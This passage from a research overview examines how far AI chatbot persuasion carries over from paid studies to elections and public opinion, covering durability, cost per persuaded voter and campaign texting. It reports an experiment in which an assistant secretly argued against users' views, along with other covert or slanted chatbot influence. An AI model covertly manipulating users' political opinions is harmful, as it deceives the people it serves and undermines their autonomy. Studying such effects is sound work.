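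Accounting for cost even changes how the human groups rank. This table uses the pay rates in the expert comparison and assumes 14 minutes per conversation. It includes the average bonus per conversation but leaves out prizes, preparation and waiting time.

| Group | Pay per conversation | Effect (points) | Pay per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | £2.80 | 4.7 | £0.60 |
| Tournament winners | £13.60 | 7.2 | £1.89 |
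| Elite debaters | £15.50 | 8.3 | £1.87 |
| Canvassers | £32.67 | 6.9 | £4.73 |

Ordinary workers were the least persuasive group per conversation but the cheapest per point, at about a third of the debaters' cost. A campaign with a limited budget and plenty of willing listeners might do better to hire them than debaters. The researchers set these pay rates to attract and motivate participants, so they are not market prices. A full comparison with AI would also need to include the cost of finding people willing to talk.

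### A checklist for a fair comparison

Someone planning or reading a comparison between human and AI persuaders can check whether the researchers did the following:

- **Purpose:** They decided in advance whether to measure what each persuader can achieve in practice or how well it argues under equal limits. The first calls for an uncapped AI and the second for a capped one.
- **Assignment:** Chance decided who met a human and who met an AI, and people who could not find a free human partner were not quietly moved to the AI. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, 66 of the 141 people in the AI condition had arrived this way, though the AI's lead held without them.
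- **Throughput:** They reported words, response times and claims for both sides, and varied length and delay separately if they wanted to explain the result.
- **Accuracy:** They checked the claims of humans and AI by the same method.
- **Partner beliefs:** They gave everyone the same information about their partner and asked at the end who people thought it was.
- **Tools:** Humans could use the notes and prepared answers that they would have in real work.
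- **Practice:** Both sides had a comparable chance to learn from measured results, or the researchers reported how unequal that chance was.
- **Medium:** The format matched the setting to which they apply the result.
- **Unit:** They stated whether the lead is per conversation, per hour or per pound, and gave enough detail on time and pay for readers to work out the others.

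## From a paid study to everyday influence

The effects measured so far come from people whom researchers paid to have a conversation. An argument from those effects to real power over elections or public opinion needs four more premises:

1. People will have the conversation when nobody pays them to take part in a study.
2. The effect lasts until it matters.
3. Repeated contact adds up.
4. Opponents do not cancel it.

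A large effect in a study can produce only a small change in public opinion. If a chatbot moves people by 13 points, 1% of the public talks with it and 40% of the effect remains on election day, average opinion shifts by 13 × 0.01 × 0.4, or about 0.05 points. Some goals depend on fewer assumptions. People sign petitions or pay fraudsters on the spot, so those effects don't have to last, and a fraudster usually has no opponent arguing the other side.

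### Whether people will talk to it

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure". Chen and colleagues (2025) instead advertised a chatbot on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. One advertisement offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote two or more. About 1% therefore took part even when offered payment, and a campaign might do worse because people tend to respond more readily to a university.

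Campaigns that text voters get similar results. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000, or about 0.9%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

A partner at Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, gave higher figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. He said 5% to 10% of people reply, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Both sets of figures could be true if the firm texts each person several times, or if the total includes the chatbot's own replies.

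A reply also involves much less engagement than the 14-minute exchange typical of the expert comparison. By the firm's own percentages, only 0.5% to 2% of the people it texts go on to have a long conversation. Those people may respond differently from paid participants. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, participants from Prolific seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta.

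### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their expert comparison. In the opinion studies, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. This table shows the effects on those people, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Persuader | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
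|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 but remained statistically significant. The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, but these shares are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer, since the intervals for both extend to about 26%.

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave this time. The researchers did not preregister any of these follow-ups, but people who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human returned at similar rates, so uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the opinion results.

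Over shorter periods, more of the effect remains. Chen and colleagues found that five weeks after a conversation about college fees for illegal immigrants, the chatbot's effect on a five-point scale had fallen from 0.36 to 0.21, or 57% of its original size. Its effect on the share of people supporting the policy fell further, from about 13 percentage points to about 5. The effect of the video of a teacher faded at almost the same rate as the chatbot's. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could make them more confident.

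This premise is therefore true over weeks but mostly false over months. A campaign can work around this by holding its conversations in the last few days before a vote. Someone who wants to change a country's opinions for years would have to keep persuading people.

### Whether repeated contact adds up

In theory, repetition could more than make up for fading. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 60% of any change survives until the next conversation a month later. The total just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 16, then 19.6, and would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.6), or 25. This assumes the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely if the chatbot has already used its best arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

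*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a weaker kind of repetition, in which a chatbot slips arguments into ordinary use. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants used the assistant for four weeks before the experiment began, so that they would get to know and trust it.

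The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them, with 632 people, also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

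| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign on the opinion scale. The covert campaign's effect only just passed the preregistered test on that scale, and the 1-point change in support could easily be due to chance.

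The main obstacle was that the assistant rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up in talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, it had reached only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the subject.

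Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who did receive a covert argument, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested many natural openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but were no more persuaded. One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. Sentences mentioning basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

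The effect of the covert arguments may also have faded, because many of them were weeks old by the final survey, while the open conversation had just ended. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers did not plan this analysis, and the people in it were not a random group, so the result is only suggestive.

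This experiment is good evidence that occasional hidden remarks change few minds. It is much weaker evidence about repeated full conversations, because people averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks. An earlier test on the same platform suggests that a topic has to be the main subject of conversation for opinions to change. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a version of the assistant that favoured it, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

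Users exposed to the covert campaign also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were only about 0.13 points on five-point scales, and they did not use the assistant detectably less during the experiment. A company that argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more people but also be easier to catch.

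### Whether opponents cancel it

Researchers have tested this premise least. The closest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment, where a second conversation with an AI more than reversed the false belief the first had encouraged. In the Canadian election experiment, the AIs arguing for the two candidates had fairly similar effects on stated votes, so most of the change would cancel out if every voter talked with both and the effects added up.

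Opposing campaigns cancel out only if both reach the same people with equally good systems. One side may adopt the technology sooner, and experts told NPR that Republicans had taken it up faster than Democrats. Effects also fade, so the side that speaks last will have lost less of its influence by election day. Many persuaders, such as those seeking donations to Save the Children, face no organised opponent.

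Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that if rival campaigns depend on the same few AI companies, those companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This could happen even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues combined participation and duration into a single figure, the cost of persuading one voter. They estimated that this costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with an online video advertisement. (The journal version gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.) The calculation for a chatbot can be written as

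`cost per persuaded voter = (a / p + k) / e`

where `a` is the cost of showing one person the invitation, `p` is the share who start a conversation, `k` is the cost of each conversation and `e` is the share of those people whom it persuades.

The paid Meta advertisement cost $96.35 and reached 8,253 people, so `a` is about 1.2 cents. With 102 conversations, `p` is 1.24%, and finding each participant cost 94 cents. Gift cards and computing added about $1.70 per conversation. The researchers set `e` at 5%, which was the effect on policy support about a month later. The cost is therefore (0.94 + 1.70) / 0.05, or about $53.

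This table shows how the result changes with the participation rate if everything else stays the same.

| Participation rate | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|
| 5% | $39 |
| 1.24% (observed) | $53 |
| 0.5% | $81 |
| 0.1% | $267 |

The chatbot is no longer cheaper than the advertisement, at $100 per persuaded voter, when participation falls below about 0.35%. Higher participation can't bring the chatbot's cost below $34 per persuaded voter, because payments and computing alone cost that much. Without the $1 offer, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on advertising for 55 conversations, or $74 per persuaded voter. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least two messages raises the cost of the paid version from $53 to about $73 per persuaded voter.

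The comparison depends even more on an assumption about advertisements. People in a survey have to watch the video, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of its effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%, and the researchers used 1%. At 5 cents per viewing, that gives 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01), or $100. The median would give about $7, which would make the chatbot at least six times as expensive as the advertisement.

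The researchers made no such reduction for the chatbot, although they acknowledge that its effect may also be smaller outside a survey. If the effect were half as large, every chatbot figure above would double. Better models would lower the figures. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots raised support for the same policy by about 20 points instead of 13. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost would fall by about a third. The term "persuaded voter" is also generous, since someone who comes to support one policy may not change their vote.

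Cost matters less if too few people can be persuaded. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people, or about one in every 2,300 who saw it.

### The case that laboratory skill has not reached the world

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, its influence should already be visible. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this but lost badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI messages had been winning people over, Tadepalli would have expected Republicans to beat their polls.

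Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on groups that misused ChatGPT described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Separately, one midterm campaign that used chatbots to text voters found that only 1.7% responded.

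Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is easy but getting someone's attention in the first place is hard. Linch, writing for the research group Forethought, agrees and calls the experimental settings "quite contrived".

The strongest part of this case is the low response to campaign texts, which agrees with the other evidence on participation. The election results are weaker evidence. An advertisement made with AI is still an advertisement, so its failure is little evidence about the effect of conversations. Polls also couldn't reveal an effect of the size one should expect. If 5% of voters talked with a campaign's chatbot and 5% of those changed their vote, one voter in 400 would switch, which is too few to detect with a four-point polling error. The midterms are evidence against AI swinging elections by large amounts,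 but they can't rule out smaller effects.

The influence operations are also a selective sample, because OpenAI can report only the ones it finds. An operation that attracted real conversations without OpenAI noticing would not appear in the reports.

### The case that influence is growing or hidden

Campaign texting is expanding despite the low response. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025. By July 2026 it had reached about half of its target of more than 100 for the year, according to NPR. In October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described a growing number of campaigns doing the same, including one for a Democratic candidate who is "personally pretty against AI". The likely gains are small. If 5% of the roughly 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin changed their vote, the assistant won about 500 votes in a statewide race that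 was not close.

A more serious possibility is influence through the assistants people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots each week, so a company that wanted to persuade them would not have to recruit anyone. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. The analysis implies that, of every million conversations, about 57,500 touched on politics or social issues, 5,100 concerned elections or voting, and 100 asked for a voting recommendation.

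These shares are small, but someone who asks a chatbot how to vote gives it the kind of opening that the covert assistant rarely found. The effect of a slanted answer might be closer to that of the open conversation than to that of a passing remark about basic income. But Velez and colleagues note that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

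The secret experiment on ChangeMyView also shows that AI can persuade people outside a paid study, but the people it persuaded had all asked for counterarguments, which few people do.

If a company secretly instructed its chatbot to favour one side, the answers would contain evidence of it, and outsiders could look for that evidence by regularly asking the same questions. In May 2025, users quickly noticed when xAI's Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A slight slant in answers to political questions would be much harder to spot.

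Measuring the effect on voters is harder still. A 1-point change in support could decide a close election, but the covert experiment, with 2,566 people in its final comparison, could not distinguish a change that small from zero. A similar study would need about 37,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Campaigns could provide better evidence by texting only a random half of their lists. US voter files record who voted, so comparing the halves would show any effect on turnout. To measure the effect on vote choice, researchers could survey both halves after the election, or randomise whole precincts and compare the official counts. Either method would count everyone the campaign tried to reach, including the 98% or 99% who never replied.
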